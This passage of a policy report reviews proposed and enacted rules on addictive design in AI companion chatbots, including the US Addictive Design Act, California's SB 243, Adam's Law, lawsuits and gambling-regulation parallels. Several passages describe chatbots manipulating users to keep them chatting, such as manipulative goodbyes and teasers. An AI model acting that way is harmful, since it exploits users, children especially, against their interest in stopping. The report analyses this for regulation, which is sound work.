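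The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and features such as loot boxes. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states will then have to agree on a text, so the act won't bind companies for some time.

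China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft told companies not to design services with the aim of replacing users' social relationships or making users dependent. It also required companies to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to intervene when users showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. Intervening would be difficult without closely monitoring what people tell their chatbots. The approach has a domestic precedent in China's limits on minors' time playing online video games.

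### The Addictive Design Act

Becca Balint, a Democratic congresswoman from Vermont, introduced the Addictive Design Act on 27 July 2026 with three co-sponsors, and the U.S. House referred it to two committees. Congress had still done little to regulate AI by late October, according to Levy. The bill will expire unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Addictive Design Act of 2026* (2026) would bar companies from offering anyone under 18 a chatbot with addictive design features. It defines these as elements designed to mimic human behaviour, to build or engage in an emotional relationship with the user, or to ensure that the user continues. It lists six examples, some supported by much more evidence than others.

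| Feature in the bill | Closest evidence | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Typing bubbles | Shen and Yoon's argument that word-by-word display builds anticipation, with no measurements | Untested |
| Avatars | A trial in which a more engaging voice made no significant difference, though it did not test avatars | Untested |
| Stored personal information from earlier conversations | Reddit users who blamed customisation for their problem | Suggestive, but they did not single out memory |
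| Requiring more engagement or payment to continue | Experiments in which a teaser briefly kept people chatting | Some support for teasers, none for payment |
| Conversations longer than two hours | Worse outcomes among the heaviest users, and gambling trials in which long breaks interrupted play | Plausible, but the cause of the worse outcomes is unclear |
| Impersonating a real person | None on compulsive use | Depends on other harms, such as deception |

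The payment rule could backfire, because a charge for continuing may exploit a child who is attached to a character but may also give the child a reason to stop. The time rule would apply to each conversation separately, so a teenager could open a new one after an hour and 59 minutes. California's daily limit avoids this problem.

The six examples do not include manipulative goodbyes, which have better experimental support than anything on the list, although the experiments involved adults. The bill's general definition would probably cover them if a company designed them. But the definition includes anything meant to mimic human behaviour, whether or not it makes stopping harder, so it could also cover a maths tutor that says "Good question" in a friendly tone.

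News reports, such as IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), gave the penalty as up to $5,000 for each affected minor. The bill's text sets $5,000 for each violation and counts a related series of events as one violation. If an app with 100,000 underage users broke the rule, the reported version would allow a penalty of up to $500 million. Under the bill's text, the company could argue that it owed only $5,000 because launching the app was a single violation. Adam's Law avoids this ambiguity by setting penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

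The bill's research provisions may be its most useful part. Universities with federal grants under the bill could demand relevant data from chatbot companies, which would have to remove identifying information first. A company that refused could face a penalty of up to $10 million per research project. Researchers could use the data to test several features that the bill would already have banned for minors.

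### Lawsuits over addictive design

People who believe a product harmed them can sue without waiting for a new statute. In the United States, the most important recent cases concern social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in total to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety.

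The woman's lawyers in the Los Angeles case focused on design features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A chatbot company would find Section 230 harder to rely on because its own model writes the replies, though courts have not settled whether the law applies.

The social media verdicts do not establish that chatbots are defective. Jury verdicts do not bind other courts, and Meta and YouTube said they would appeal. A person suing a chatbot company would also have to show that a particular feature contributed substantially to the harm, which would be difficult while the direction of cause and effect remains unsettled.

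An earlier case gave some indication of how courts might treat chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company in Florida. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

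Levy reports that eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. To prove the deception allegation, the states would not need to show that anyone used ChatGPT compulsively.

Lawsuits can produce evidence that surveys can't, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. For example, staff objected to the launch of OpenAI's HH model while return visits rose, and a record like that would help a jury decide what the company knew. But lawsuits come after the harm and depend on someone being willing to spend years on a case, and settlements often keep the documents private.

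### What the laws leave out of gambling regulation

The new laws borrow time limits, warnings and bans on certain inducements from gambling regulation, but leave out most of the system that makes such rules enforceable.

In Britain, a company needs a licence before it can offer gambling, and the Gambling Commission can suspend or revoke it. The American chatbot laws let a company launch a companion app without such permission, and the attorney general can sue later if it breaks the rules. A federal licensing system would let a regulator act sooner, but it would also burden small developers and would not cover models that people run at home. A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, the bill could introduce a form of advance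 approval while removing some of the state protections for children.

Independent laboratories test British gambling games before release. Adam's Law comes closest to requiring the same for chatbots. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. Independent audits become compulsory in 2029, when new chatbots will need one before release. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which leaves out many companion apps.

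The audits mainly check whether a company has suitable policies and follows them. The law also counts psychological harm only if it is "severe and reasonably foreseeable", so an assessment could miss a chatbot that keeps many children up half an hour too late. Testing the chatbot's behaviour directly would add a lot. If a chatbot responds manipulatively to 1% of goodbyes, a tester who says goodbye 200 times has an 87% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The tester would have to repeat this after each major update, whereas a slot machine's approved software normally stays the same until the maker submits a new version.

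The state laws give outside researchers little information. California keeps the full audit reports it receives confidential, and companies have to publish only a high-level summary. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report annually how often they refer users to crisis services, but these figures will not show how many people have tried and failed to cut down their use.

Research funding is another large gap. Since April 2025 Britain has charged gambling companies a compulsory levy, which the government expected to raise about £100 million a year, with a fifth going to research. The Addictive Design Act would authorise $3 million of taxpayers' money for university research over six years, or $500,000 a year. A levy on chatbot companies could pay for long trials without letting the companies choose the researchers. It would be harder to design than the gambling levy because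 a general chatbot earns most of its revenue from uses unrelated to companionship.

### Speech, parents and adults

American chatbot laws must also comply with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to regulate speech. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a law that applies regardless of what someone says must be narrowly tailored to a significant public interest. If a law targets particular content, it must pass a much harder test called strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means available.

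The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that SB 243's ban on unpredictable rewards would fail strict scrutiny. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify preventing all users, "especially adults", from using chatbots that give such rewards. Supporters replied that chatbots can influence behaviour as well as provide information. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics called chatbots "persuasive agents" and pointed to the use of variable rewards in other digital products.

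The newer laws' limits on time and notifications seem easier to defend in court than their rules about what a chatbot says. A two-hour daily limit applies whatever a child is discussing, and a ban on push notifications applies regardless of their wording. But an official enforcing a rule against excessive praise would have to read the conversation and decide how much praise was too much. Courts may regard that as regulating content, unless they decide that a chatbot's replies are a product feature and not protected speech.

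The Addictive Design Act's findings seem written to survive strict scrutiny, since they call restricting young people's access "the only effective means" of addressing the risks. That is a strong claim, given that the bill would also fund research into what those risks are. California has already chosen a less restrictive approach that will let parents adjust the defaults.

Critics also object that such laws take decisions away from families. The CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require parental consent and "family accounts" that let parents manage their children's use, according to Senator Curtis's office. Mullin (2026) makes the EFF's case against the bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. A 16-year-old may need privacy from his parents more than protection from a chatbot when he asks it about something he can't discuss at home.

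*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns against moral panic and against copying ineffective social media rules. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and fears a patchwork of laws that is costly to follow and protects children poorly. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Adam's Law partly meets this objection because its time limits are defaults, but they stay in place for a teenager whose parents never link an account.

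Rules for children also affect adults. New York requires providers to check ages by several methods, at least one of which must not rely on government identification, and to delete the data afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California lets an operator skip age checks if it gives everyone the children's protections. An adult on such a service could face a two-hour daily limit until the operator knew she was not a child. Even adults who have never had trouble stopping would have to give up some privacy or freedom.

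Lawmakers have mostly avoided restricting adults directly. S. 4199, a bill before the U.S. Congress, states that compulsive chatbot use may pose risks for all users, but that minors are more susceptible to addictive design. This is a reasonable basis for stricter rules for children, but such rules do not help a 30-year-old who deletes and reinstalls a companion app every week. Many of the clearest accounts of compulsive use also come from people whose ages nobody has checked.

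A law could help adults without capping everyone's hours. For example, it could require companies to let users set a midnight cutoff for themselves, and to enforce it until morning. A regulator would not have to decide which conversations were good for people.
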